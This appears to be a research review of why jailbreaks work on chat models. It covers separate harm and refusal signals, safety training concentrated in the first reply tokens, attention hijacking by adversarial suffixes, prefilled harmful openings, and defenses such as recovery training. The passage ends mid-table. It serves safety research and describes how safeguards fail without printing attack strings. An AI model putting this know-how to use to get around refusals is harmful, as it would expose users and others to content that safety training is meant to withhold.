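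Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including the template. That weak effect is consistent with refusal forming late, but adding the directions at different tokens means the test compares two somewhat different interventions. They also had to reword the question for different models, because these small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. They found similar results with other wordings and in Llama 3. The study shows that the two signals can be separated in models of this size, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as an existence proof, not a full account of how models encode harm.

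Later work found the separation in more models. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to tie the two directions together, reports that the directions diverge in certain layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama 3.1, they diverge most in the late layers. The paper also reports the same structure across five model families.

### Which attacks leave the harm signal intact

To see what happens under attack, Zhao and colleagues gave each request a harm score:

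harm score = average over layers of [similarity to the harmful center − similarity to the harmless center]

Similarity here is cosine similarity at the last token of the request. A request with a similarity of 0.7 to the harmful center and 0.5 to the harmless one in every layer would have a harm score of 0.2. The refusal score is calculated the same way at the last template token. The researchers call these scores the model's "beliefs" about harm and refusal, but the scores only measure how close a request's activations are to two averages. A positive harm score means that the model represents the request more like typical harmful requests than like typical harmless ones.

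They compared three types of attack: adversarial suffixes, prewritten jailbreak scripts into which the attacker inserts a request, and persuasive prompts, which rewrite the request to include arguments for answering it. Suffixes and scripts generally made the refusal score negative, while the harm score often stayed high. Some persuasive prompts made the harm score negative.

Zhao and colleagues also use the harm score as a detector, called Latent Guard, that flags any request scoring above zero. The table shows how many harmful requests Latent Guard flagged among those the models answered.

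| Harmful requests that the model answered | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Inside a prewritten script | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Rewritten persuasively | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| With no attack | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

Suffixes look like a clear case of trigger failure in all three models, because the harm signal is on the harmful side in at least nine cases out of ten and the model still answers. Scripts look the same in the two Llama models, but in Qwen2 nearly half of the successful ones fell on the harmless side. Between a quarter and more than half of the successful persuasive prompts also fell on the harmless side, so recognition failure could explain many of them. However, a persuasive rewrite also changes the request's content, often by presenting it as education or defense, so some of the rewritten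 requests may really be less harmful than the originals.

The last row covers undisguised harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered. More than 40% of these had harm scores on the harmless side, so a model can evidently fail to refuse even a plain request because it doesn't recognize the harm. The benchmark and the model's developers may also disagree about whether some of these requests are harmful.

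The high figures could overstate how well recognition survives. A detector that flagged every odd-looking prompt would also score 100% on suffixes and scripts, and Zhao and colleagues did not report how theirs performed on harmless requests with the same suffixes or inside the same scripts. Their detector did correctly classify 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. This shows that alarming words alone don't usually make it flag a request, but the attack's format still could. The matched comparison that Chowdhury and colleagues use for role-play would show whether it does.

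The low figures could also understate what the model recognizes. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version of the detector found only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. After the researchers added a few examples from the relevant category to the harmful center, it found 83% to 95%. The model's activations already distinguished these texts from harmless ones, but the original center was in the wrong place to show it. A negative harm score therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to recognize harm. Zhao and colleagues also note that zero may not be the right cut-off.

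The harm signal differs between kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories. The same comparison for refusal directions gave 0.89. In the reply inversion test, subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model classify all harmful requests in that category as harmless. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them, and subtracting the average over all categories did so for 52%. A single harmfulness direction is therefore an average over related but distinct signals, and an unfamiliar kind of harm may express it only weakly.

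### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, drew a similar distinction using a different method. For each of seven categories of harm, they used sparse autoencoders to find the features that contribute most to refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Suppressing these shared features stopped refusals more effectively than suppressing the features specific to a category. Yeo and colleagues therefore treat the shared features as refusal features and the specific ones as harm features.

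These labels assume that whatever appears in every category is refusal, but a general sense of harm would also appear in every category. The search also began with features close to the refusal direction, so it may have missed harm features that point elsewhere.

To study attacks, Yeo and colleagues used harmful requests rewritten to look harmless. They had GPT-4o restore the plain wording, kept the cases in which the model refused the plain version, and compared the features in the two versions. This comparison is better controlled than a simple detection test because both versions ask for much the same thing. When the model complied with the rewrite, refusal features fell by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama, while harm features fell by 49% in Gemma but only 10% in Llama. When the model refused the rewrite as well, refusal features fell by only 18% in Gemma and 10% in Llama.

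Disguising the request mostly weakened the refusal signal in Llama and left the harm features in place, but in Gemma it weakened both. The large changes in Gemma came mainly from the last template tokens, where harm features may influence refusal directly. Even so, the same type of attack can produce a nearly pure trigger failure in one model and what Ifebi and colleagues call a mixed failure in another.

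Leong and colleagues found that successful attacks on Llama 3 8B weakened what they call harmfulness features at every template token position. Under failed attacks, the signal at the last few positions started low, then rose sharply in the middle layers to the level of an ordinary harmful request. But they extracted these features by contrasting harmful and harmless requests at the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster mainly by refusal. The signal that fell may therefore have been largely a refusal signal, in which case the result would not contradict the idea that a model still recognizes harm under a successful attack.

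The template tokens probably carry a harm signal as well as a refusal signal. A middle-layer probe trained on those tokens could also distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones across the first 50 tokens of the reply. The harmful replies came from successful attacks, so the model wasn't refusing while it wrote them, and a probe that detected only refusal should not have been able to tell them apart from harmless replies. The safest reading is that refusal is the stronger signal at the last template token, and that attacks can reduce both signals in the template while the harm signal at the end of the request remains.

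### Whether the model uses the signal

Information that a probe can read from a model need not play any part in refusal. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for moral content on 25 checkpoints of Olmo 3, from early in pretraining to the finished chat model, and the probes were 100% accurate on every one. Most of the pretraining checkpoints came long before any refusal training, so the probes could read moral content in models that had not yet learned to refuse.

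The harm signal does feed into refusal, at least on plain requests. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features, the refusal features at the template tokens fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of 100 times as many features reduced them by 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also made the model much less likely to begin its reply with "I", the usual first word of a refusal.

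The strength of this connection varies between models. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests produced far fewer refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen2 than in Llama 3, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harm signal may not always be enough to cause a refusal. Refusal in Olmo 3 relies on a narrow harm cue, which also suggests that a model can represent a request as wrong in ways that its refusal mechanism barely uses.

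It is harder to show that the signal that survives a jailbreak is the one that normally leads to refusal. An attack could remove the part that refusal depends on and leave another part that a probe can still read. In the detection test, for example, a suffix leaves the original request in the prompt, so we would expect some activity related to its topic to survive anyway. The reply inversion test makes this explanation less likely, because it shows that the model can use the harmfulness direction to judge a request. But Zhao and colleagues ran that test on requests without jailbreaks, and their evidence for jailbroken requests consists of scores.

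Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The models began to answer other harmful requests too, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed, however many examples the researchers used. A refusal direction computed after fine-tuning still caused refusals when the researchers added it to harmless requests, although its effect weakened slightly with more examples. Fine-tuning seems to have left the harm and refusal signals largely intact but weakened the link by which the harm signal activates refusal.

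The link from harm to refusal may be easy to weaken because the two signals form at different stages of training. In Olmo 3, the directions that carry moral content were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their final pretrained state. The refusal direction of the finished chat model had a similarity of only 0.155 to its counterpart in the pretrained model, so post-training built most of it. These results come from one model, and moral content is broader than harmfulness. Still, they fit the version of mismatched generalization that leads to trigger failures, in which only the link from harm to refusal is narrow.

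### Recognition during the reply

The harm signal can also grow after the model has begun to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that open a model's turn into unfinished replies and measured the activations at those tokens. As a harmful reply continued, these activations became easier to distinguish from those for harmless replies. This separation appeared in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. At the end of the prompt, harmful and harmless cases were sometimes still hard to tell apart, which is another reason not to treat a single reading there as the model's final assessment.

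Leong and colleagues used a related signal to interrupt harmful replies. They monitored each reply with a harmfulness probe and strengthened the harm features whenever the probe detected harmful content. Against an attack that rewrites requests repeatedly, success rates fell from 94.3% to 11.9% in Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% in Llama 3 8B. Strengthening features of this kind can make a model refuse almost anything, so these refusals are weak evidence of what the model would have done with the signal without the intervention. It is more relevant that the probe could detect the harm while the model was complying. By then, however, the activations reflect the harmful text the model has already written as well as the request, so they can't show whether the model recognized the request as harmful before it started to answer.

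## Why is safety behavior concentrated in the first few output tokens?

A model that has begun to answer a harmful request usually continues, even while its activations represent what it is writing as harmful. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to shallow safety alignment, in which safety training changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the reply. If the model opens with a refusal, the rest of the reply is almost always safe, but if it opens any other way, safety training has much less influence on what follows.

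### Measuring the depth of safety training

To measure depth, researchers compare a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with the aligned chat model that developers made from it. They give both models the same request x and the same first few tokens of a reply, then compare the probabilities that the two assign to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns this comparison into one number for each position k:

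KL(k) = Σ P_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × ln [ P_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and y₁…yₖ₋₁ is the reply so far. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose only two first words are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the base model gives the refusal word a probability of 10% and the aligned model gives it 95%, the divergence is about 2.0. If, later in the reply, the base model gives one of two possible words 50% and the aligned model gives it 55%, the divergence is only 0.005.

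Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests in 11 categories from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Aligned models hardly ever write harmful replies to such requests, so the researchers generated the replies with a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training no longer worked. For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, they then computed the average divergence at each token position in these fixed replies. In both families it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A few words into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicts the next word much as a model without safety training would.

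*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar curve for Llama 3.1 8B. The value fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later, so some difference remains at later positions.

### The refusal phrase as a shortcut

Aligned models start their refusals in very similar ways. On HEx-PHI, the Llama 2 chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test the effect of such an opening alone, Qi and colleagues supplied one to the base models and let them finish the reply.

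The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when its reply had no set opening, but to only 2.1% when the reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. With four other refusal phrases, the rates were 5.4% to 16.4% for Llama 2 and 2.7% to 14.1% for Gemma. Neither model had refusal training, so they had presumably learned from ordinary text that someone who starts to refuse rarely goes on to help.

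Safety training could exploit this. Suppose it did nothing except make Llama 2 open with the most effective phrase 98% of the time. The expected rate of harmful answers would be

0.98 × 2.1% + 0.02 × 68.6% ≈ 3.4%

Such a model would look safe in an ordinary test, but it would behave as before after any other opening. The calculation assumes that the two rates stay fixed and training changes only how often the phrase appears. The 68.6% is also an average over the openings the base model produces, which may include some refusals. But even if every reply without the phrase were harmful, only 4.1% of all replies would be harmful.

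The choice of phrase matters more. After a bare "I apologize", the base model still gave harmful answers 14.4% of the time, and the same calculation gives 15.5%. The real chat model gave no harmful answers, with or without a supplied phrase. The opening can therefore account for most of the safety improvement, but the chat model has probably also learned to follow a short apology with a refusal more reliably than the base model.

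### Why training permits the shortcut

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rarely train a model on replies that start out harmful and then recover. Fine-tuning uses example replies, and people don't naturally write one that begins to explain a crime and then stops and refuses. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for replies it generates itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalize what it would do after one.

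The probability of a whole harmful reply h₁h₂h₃… is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂h₃… | x, h₁)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful reply close to zero just by making its first token unlikely. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the model will still complete the harmful reply with probability one if anything makes it produce that token.

Preference tuning is a partial exception. It often uses complete harmful replies as examples to avoid, so it also trains the model, to some extent, against later harmful tokens. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why the early tokens should still change most. They paired each of 256 harmful requests with a refusal and a harmful reply, then measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each next token of those replies. The probability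 rose sharply after the first few positions in both kinds of reply, so a base model can already continue either kind once it has begun.

A model learns little from a token that it already predicts. When a model is trained to imitate a token to which it gives probability p, training directly pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.99 for a refusal word with a probability of 0.01, but only 0.05 for a later word with a probability of 0.95. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for idealized models whose later predictions are almost certain. In their measurements, however, the later probabilities were around 0.5, so the argument predicts that models learn less at later positions but still learn something there.

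Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the training signal concentrates on the positions where a reply's harmfulness is decided and vanishes beyond them. On this view, the first tokens matter because they usually determine whether a chat model will help. If later tokens determined this, safety training should have its main effect there.

### What happens when the opening changes

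If safety depends on the first few tokens of a reply, a model should comply more often when its reply starts with part of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues tested this on the Llama 2 chat model. It went on to give a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases after five such tokens and in 57.0% after 40, so most of the increase came from the first five. Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that 25 tokens of a harmful reply cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

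A chat model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so it will also occasionally start a reply without refusing. When Qi and colleagues drew many replies per request under varied sampling settings and counted only the worst one, Llama 2 gave a harmful answer to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests.

Further fine-tuning also has its largest effect at the start of the reply. Training on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few steps, and the probabilities of the first tokens changed the most. Harmless data had a similar but milder effect. Fine-tuning on a dialogue summarization task raised the rate to 25.5%, with nearly all of the increase at the very beginning of training. Qi and colleagues suggest that chat models tend to open with a pleasantry, while task data goes straight to the answer. The resulting large correction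 to the first tokens could also disturb refusal openings.

They also tested whether the early changes cause the loss of safety. They repeated the harmful fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens and a weak penalty for later tokens. The model then gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the weak penalty on every token, the rate was 86.2%, so the improvement came from protecting the first five tokens. The method also depended on starting training gradually, and the rate rose to 29.1% without this. These tests used plain requests, so they show that protecting the opening is enough to preserve refusal of such requests, but not that the model would recover from a harmful opening.

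### Teaching a model to recover

If models fail to recover from a harmful opening because training never shows them how, then examples of recovery should help. Qi and colleagues built such examples from 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training reply began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal; otherwise, it began with the refusal. They also included ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier replies, to keep the model useful.

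After this training, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher over the later tokens of harmful replies, so safety training now affected more of the reply. The table shows attack success rates for the Llama 2 chat model before and after this training. An adversarial suffix is a machine-optimized string added to a request.

| Test | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
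| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst of many samples, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Worst of many samples, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model remained about as useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

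The comparison uses the original chat model as its baseline, rather than a model trained on the same extra refusals without the harmful openings. Some of the improvement, particularly against suffixes and repeated sampling, could therefore come from additional safety training of any kind. The large gains on harmful openings are easier to attribute to the recovery examples, because those examples train the model to recover from such openings. But the test openings were at most 40 tokens long, well within the range covered in training.

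*Any-Depth Alignment* tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B on much longer openings. After 500 tokens of a harmful reply, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused 0% to 1.3%. Recovery training generalizes somewhat to longer openings, but its effect weakens with length. The paper concludes that the training mostly moves the point of failure deeper into the reply.

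The ability to turn back from the middle of a harmful reply is also easy to lose. Brief fine-tuning on harmless instructions reduced the rate at which the recovery-trained Gemma model refused after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made Llama 2's refusals more durable. After fine-tuning on the summarization task, the recovery-trained version gave harmful answers to 2.1% of plain requests, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary chat model. The two results involve different models and different skills. Refusing at the start of a reply may survive later training better than turning back from the middle of one.

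### Harm remains readable deep in the reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* provides evidence that a model's failure to recover is not caused by losing track of the harm in its own reply. Probes at the paper's inserted template tokens told harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes at the last token the model had written did consistently worse, and in Llama 3.1 8B the two kinds of reply became harder to separate there as the reply grew longer.

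The inserted tokens, which normally open the model's turn, also change the model's behavior without further training. When the researchers inserted them after a 500-token harmful opening and let Gemma 2 9B write up to 20 more tokens, it refused 79% to 94% of the time, more often than the recovery-trained version. Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time under the same conditions.

This fits Leong and colleagues' finding that refusal depends heavily on information at the template tokens. The model can still refuse after hundreds of harmful tokens, but it mostly does so where a turn begins. An inserted template creates a new beginning, so a refusal there doesn't show that the model would have stopped without it. Inserting the template also worked less well on a DeepSeek reasoning model, even though a probe on the same tokens detected nearly all the harmful replies. It looks like information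 about the harm was present but didn't trigger a refusal in the middle of the reply.

Another intervention suggests that safety training also shifts later token predictions toward safety, but too weakly to change the reply on its own. At each step of the reply, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap. This amplified any difference that safety training had made. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of short harmful openings from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability.

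### A deeper effect without recovery examples

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, obtained stronger effects at later token positions by changing the order of training. They took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safety behavior had already been removed and retrained them on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Their curriculum moved from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages, and each stage used the model from the previous stage as its reference model. The usual method takes the pairs in random order and keeps one reference model throughout.

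To measure depth, they computed how much training had suppressed each token of an unsafe reply:

δ(t) = ln P_before(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − ln P_after(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Across 200 unsafe replies, the mean of this measure between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 after the usual training and 9.0 after the curriculum. These values correspond to a token's probability falling to about 1/27 and 1/8,100 of what it had been. The success rate of harmful openings also fell, from 41.6% to 29.1% in Llama 3 8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen3 8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% in Yi 1.5 9B.

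These two results are less closely linked than they seem. The usual training already suppressed unsafe tokens well into the reply, yet harmful openings still worked 34% to 60% of the time. Suppressing one particular wording doesn't stop a model from choosing another harmful one. The curriculum also roughly tripled total suppression across all positions and increased it by a factor of 2.7 between positions 20 and 100, so the effect of safety training grew everywhere but didn't shift toward later tokens. The study therefore shows that training can strengthen safety in the middle of a reply without recovery examples, but leaves open whether the models became more robust because of this added depth or because the training was more effective overall.

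### Does all fine-tuning change the early tokens most?

The falling KL curve may have little to do with safety. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and aligned models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, using 1,000 examples that were mostly ordinary questions, and their curve also fell at later token positions. At 77.7% of positions, the aligned model's chosen token was also the base model's first choice. The largest changes were in stylistic words, such as greetings, transitions and disclaimers. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that the signal distinguishing the better reply in preference data often lies in that reply's early tokens.

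Bach and colleagues compared harmful and harmless contexts using a different measure. They counted the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the aligned model did. The count fell from 45 at the earliest positions to 35 later on in harmful contexts, and from 30 to 25 in harmless ones. The models therefore differed more in harmful contexts, but the difference shrank at later positions in both. The gap between harmful and harmless contexts is hard to interpret because only the harmful ones included adversarial openings. Most of the counted tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

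The objection is right about the curve. A chat model differs from its base model not only in safety but also in style, format and willingness to follow instructions, and all of these affect the opening of a response. Comparing the two models therefore can't show how much of the early difference comes from refusal training.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) separates format from safety more cleanly. It describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before a token that gives its decision. This model and an unaligned counterpart both differed sharply from the base model starting at the first token, because both begin with an assessment instead of an answer. The safety-related difference, between the aligned and unaligned models, was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded, as Young's argument predicts. In an ordinary chat model, the format and safety changes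 both occur at the opening, so the usual KL curve can't distinguish them.

Fine-tuning does not always concentrate the divergence in the first few tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout replies to safety prompts and low throughout replies to general ones. Early concentration also occurs in diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a reply in any order. *A2D* (2025) found that the divergence in these models was still highest in the early steps of generation and then declined. Early concentration therefore seems to depend on how much of the reply the model has already fixed.

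The case for shallow safety alignment therefore rests mainly on three intervention results, none of which the objection explains. A refusal phrase makes a base model much safer, a few harmful tokens make an aligned model much less safe, and protecting the first five tokens preserves refusal during harmful fine-tuning.

### The pull to continue, and the first token

These interventions confirm one half of the competing objectives explanation, the model's tendency to continue text fluently. Wei and colleagues inferred this tendency from attacks that ask the model for an agreeable opening. When researchers insert the opening into the reply themselves, without instructing the model to produce it, the model still tends to continue as the reply began. The same tendency keeps a base model refusing after an apology and an aligned model complying after a harmful opening. Since the base model already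 shows it, it must come largely from pretraining.

Mismatched generalization also fits part of the evidence. Ordinary refusal training leaves out half-written harmful replies. Adding examples of them improved behavior a great deal at the lengths included in training and less at greater lengths, as one would expect if the missing examples were the problem. The two explanations are compatible here because pretraining supplies the tendency to continue, and safety training does little to counter it in situations that the training never includes.

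Neither explains why a model would generate the wrong first token. When a researcher supplies the opening, the model doesn't generate it, and in repeated sampling a wrong first token comes up by chance. But when a request is reworded or translated, the model generates its own opening and sometimes begins to help at once. Shallow safety alignment can explain why it doesn't then correct itself. The initial error must come from something before the reply begins, such as a failure to recognize the request as harmful or a failure to trigger a refusal.

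Recovery training, which teaches a model to turn back from a harmful reply, reduced the success of adversarial suffixes on Llama 2, but on HEx-PHI about half of the original success rate remained. It did not help Gemma 2 9B against AutoDAN, an automated attack that *Any-Depth Alignment* classes as paraphrasing. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on the recovery-trained model and 92% of the time on the original. Even after this training, something has to trigger the recovery, and under AutoDAN that rarely happened.

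## What do adversarial suffixes do to the refusal signal, and do other attacks do the same?

Adversarial suffixes are machine-optimized, usually unreadable strings that attackers add to the end of harmful requests. They are convenient to study because they leave the original request unchanged. Researchers can run the request with and without the suffix, and any difference in the activations must come from the suffix.

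### One suffix in a small model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined one adversarial suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. They compared the activations at the last token of each prompt with the refusal direction.

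The cosine similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for 128 harmless requests. Adding strange text to a request is therefore not enough to suppress the refusal signal.

To find where the signal was lost, Arditi and colleagues projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed much less. They normally attend mainly to the request, but here they attended to the suffix instead.

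Arditi and colleagues point out that they analyzed only one model and one suffix, and that their analysis doesn't fully explain how suffixes work. They also observed the shift in attention without reversing it, so they could not show that it caused the loss of the refusal signal.

### The route through the template tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, ran causal tests on a much larger scale, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They tried 1,200 suffixes, each optimized for one harmful request, on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

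Because only attention moves information between tokens, the researchers could block a route by preventing one group of tokens from attending to another. In a test on 1,000 successful attacks, blocking the route from the suffix to the chat-template tokens made almost every attack fail. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, only occasionally made an attack fail.

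The suffix evidently does more than make the model begin with an agreeable word and continue from there. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by supplying the opening themselves and blocking the route to the template. When they forced the reply to begin with a word such as "Sure", nearly all the attacks still failed. When they supplied a full agreeable opening, blocking the route stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

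They also tested whether the activations at the template tokens are enough to produce compliance:

1. They formed 300 pairs, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request.
2. They ran the failed prompt, but replaced the attention outputs at its template tokens, in every layer, with those from the successful prompt.
3. They checked whether the model now complied.

The replacement made the model comply in most cases. Extending it to the first few tokens of the reply raised the share slightly, and extending it further added little. This fits Leong and colleagues' results on the template tokens. However, the attention output at a template token combines information from the whole prompt. A successful suffix adds its own information and reduces what arrives from the request. The replacement transfers both changes, so it can't show which one makes the model comply.

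To measure the two contributions, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated a dominance score for each group of tokens:

dominance of a group = ⟨y_group, y⟩ / ‖y‖²

Here y is the total attention output at the last template token in one layer, and y_group is the group's contribution to it. The scores of all groups sum to one. For example, if the total output were (4, 0), a suffix contributing (3, 1) would score 12/16 = 0.75, and a request contributing (1, −1) would score 4/16 = 0.25.

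Ben-Tov and colleagues compared adversarial suffixes with five other kinds of added text, including random text, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak that demands an agreeable opening. In the upper half of the layers, adversarial suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other additions, and the request's contribution fell sharply. They call this hijacking. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The trend held among prompts the model had refused, so it isn't simply a side effect of compliance.

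The best evidence that hijacking matters comes from weakening it. The researchers reduced the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. On a test set of 1,500 suffix attacks, success rates fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of usefulness fell by about two points at most. The intervention worked without identifying which words belonged to the suffix, so the attacks must depend heavily on a small number of unusually strong links.

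### Does attention leave the request under other attacks?

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, propose that all jailbreaks draw attention away from the harmful request. They define an attention rate as

attention to the request during the attack / attention to the request without the attack

and calculate it for every head in every layer, at the moment when the model is about to write its first token. They used 100 harmful requests and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate was about 0.8 with an unoptimized suffix and about 0.3 with the finished one. The rate also dropped in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

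They then tested two other kinds of attack. Automatically refined prompts surround the request with a misleading context, and many-shot prompts place a long series of example exchanges before it. Neither has a natural baseline, so they replaced between 0% and 100% of the surrounding text with a placeholder. As they restored more of the original text, the attacks succeeded more often and the attention rate fell.

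This shows that the pattern extends beyond suffixes, but not that it causes these attacks to succeed. In each head, attention across the prompt sums to one, so any text that attracts attention leaves less for the request. If a request receives 60% of the attention alone and 30% after a long passage is added, its rate is 0.5, whether the passage is a jailbreak or a recipe. Restoring the masked text makes the jailbreak more effective, but also more meaningful. A comparison with harmless passages of similar length would separate the effect of a better attack from the effect of more meaningful text.

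Results from defenses are suggestive too. Hu and colleagues found that two existing defenses that alter parts of the prompt raised the attention rate as they reduced attack success. Their own defense, which concentrates each head's attention on fewer tokens, also made attacks less successful. They suggest that the model may focus on the harmful request again and refuse, or it may focus on the surrounding text and lose track of what the attacker wanted. In the second case, the defense would work by moving attention even further from the request, so its success does not confirm their explanation of why attacks work.

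Ben-Tov and colleagues' handwritten jailbreak also hijacked the template tokens strongly, though less than adversarial suffixes did. Their dominance scores are not directly comparable with Hu and colleagues' attention rates, because an attention rate measures only how much weight a head gives to a token, while a dominance score also accounts for what the head copies from it. The two studies suggest that many attacks draw some attention away from the request, and that adversarial suffixes crowd out the request unusually strongly at the template tokens.

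### How harm can stay represented while refusal disappears

Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix heavily suppressed the refusal direction. According to them, Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that such suffixes did not significantly change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be true, despite seeming to conflict, because harmfulness and refusal are separate signals that are strongest at different tokens.

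Token order explains part of this. In a chat model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix therefore can't change the activations at the request tokens, including any sign of harm there, but it can change how much of that information reaches later tokens.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, most successful suffix attacks still scored as harmful at the last token of the instruction (presumably the end of the suffix), but did not score as requests to refuse at the last template token. Together with the hijacking results, this suggests that the model still represents the harm, but too little of that information reaches the template tokens to trigger a refusal.

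The same distinction affects how to read the finding in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) that most effective jailbreaks reduce a model's perception of harm. Ball and colleagues measured harm at the template token that marks the end of the instruction. Activations there mainly reflect refusal, so part of the drop was probably a loss of refusal signal. They were aware of this problem and repeated the analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens. The reductions were then smaller in three of their four models.

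The size of the drop also didn't predict success. In Qwen1.5 14B, one persona attack reduced the harm signal relatively little but succeeded on 96.9% of requests. Two other types of attack, which embedded the request among unrelated writing tasks, tended to reduce the signal most but weren't the most successful. Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks may also work in ways other than reducing the model's perception of harm.

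### Vectors that transfer and probes that do not

If different attacks all disable refusal in the same way, an intervention that counters one of them should counter the rest. Ball and colleagues tested this with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change that the attack makes to the activations at the end of the instruction:

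v = mean of [h(request with the jailbreak) − h(request alone)]

They then subtracted each vector from the activations of prompts that had succeeded with the same or a different type of attack. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that still succeeded.

| Source of the subtracted vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed agreeable opening | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
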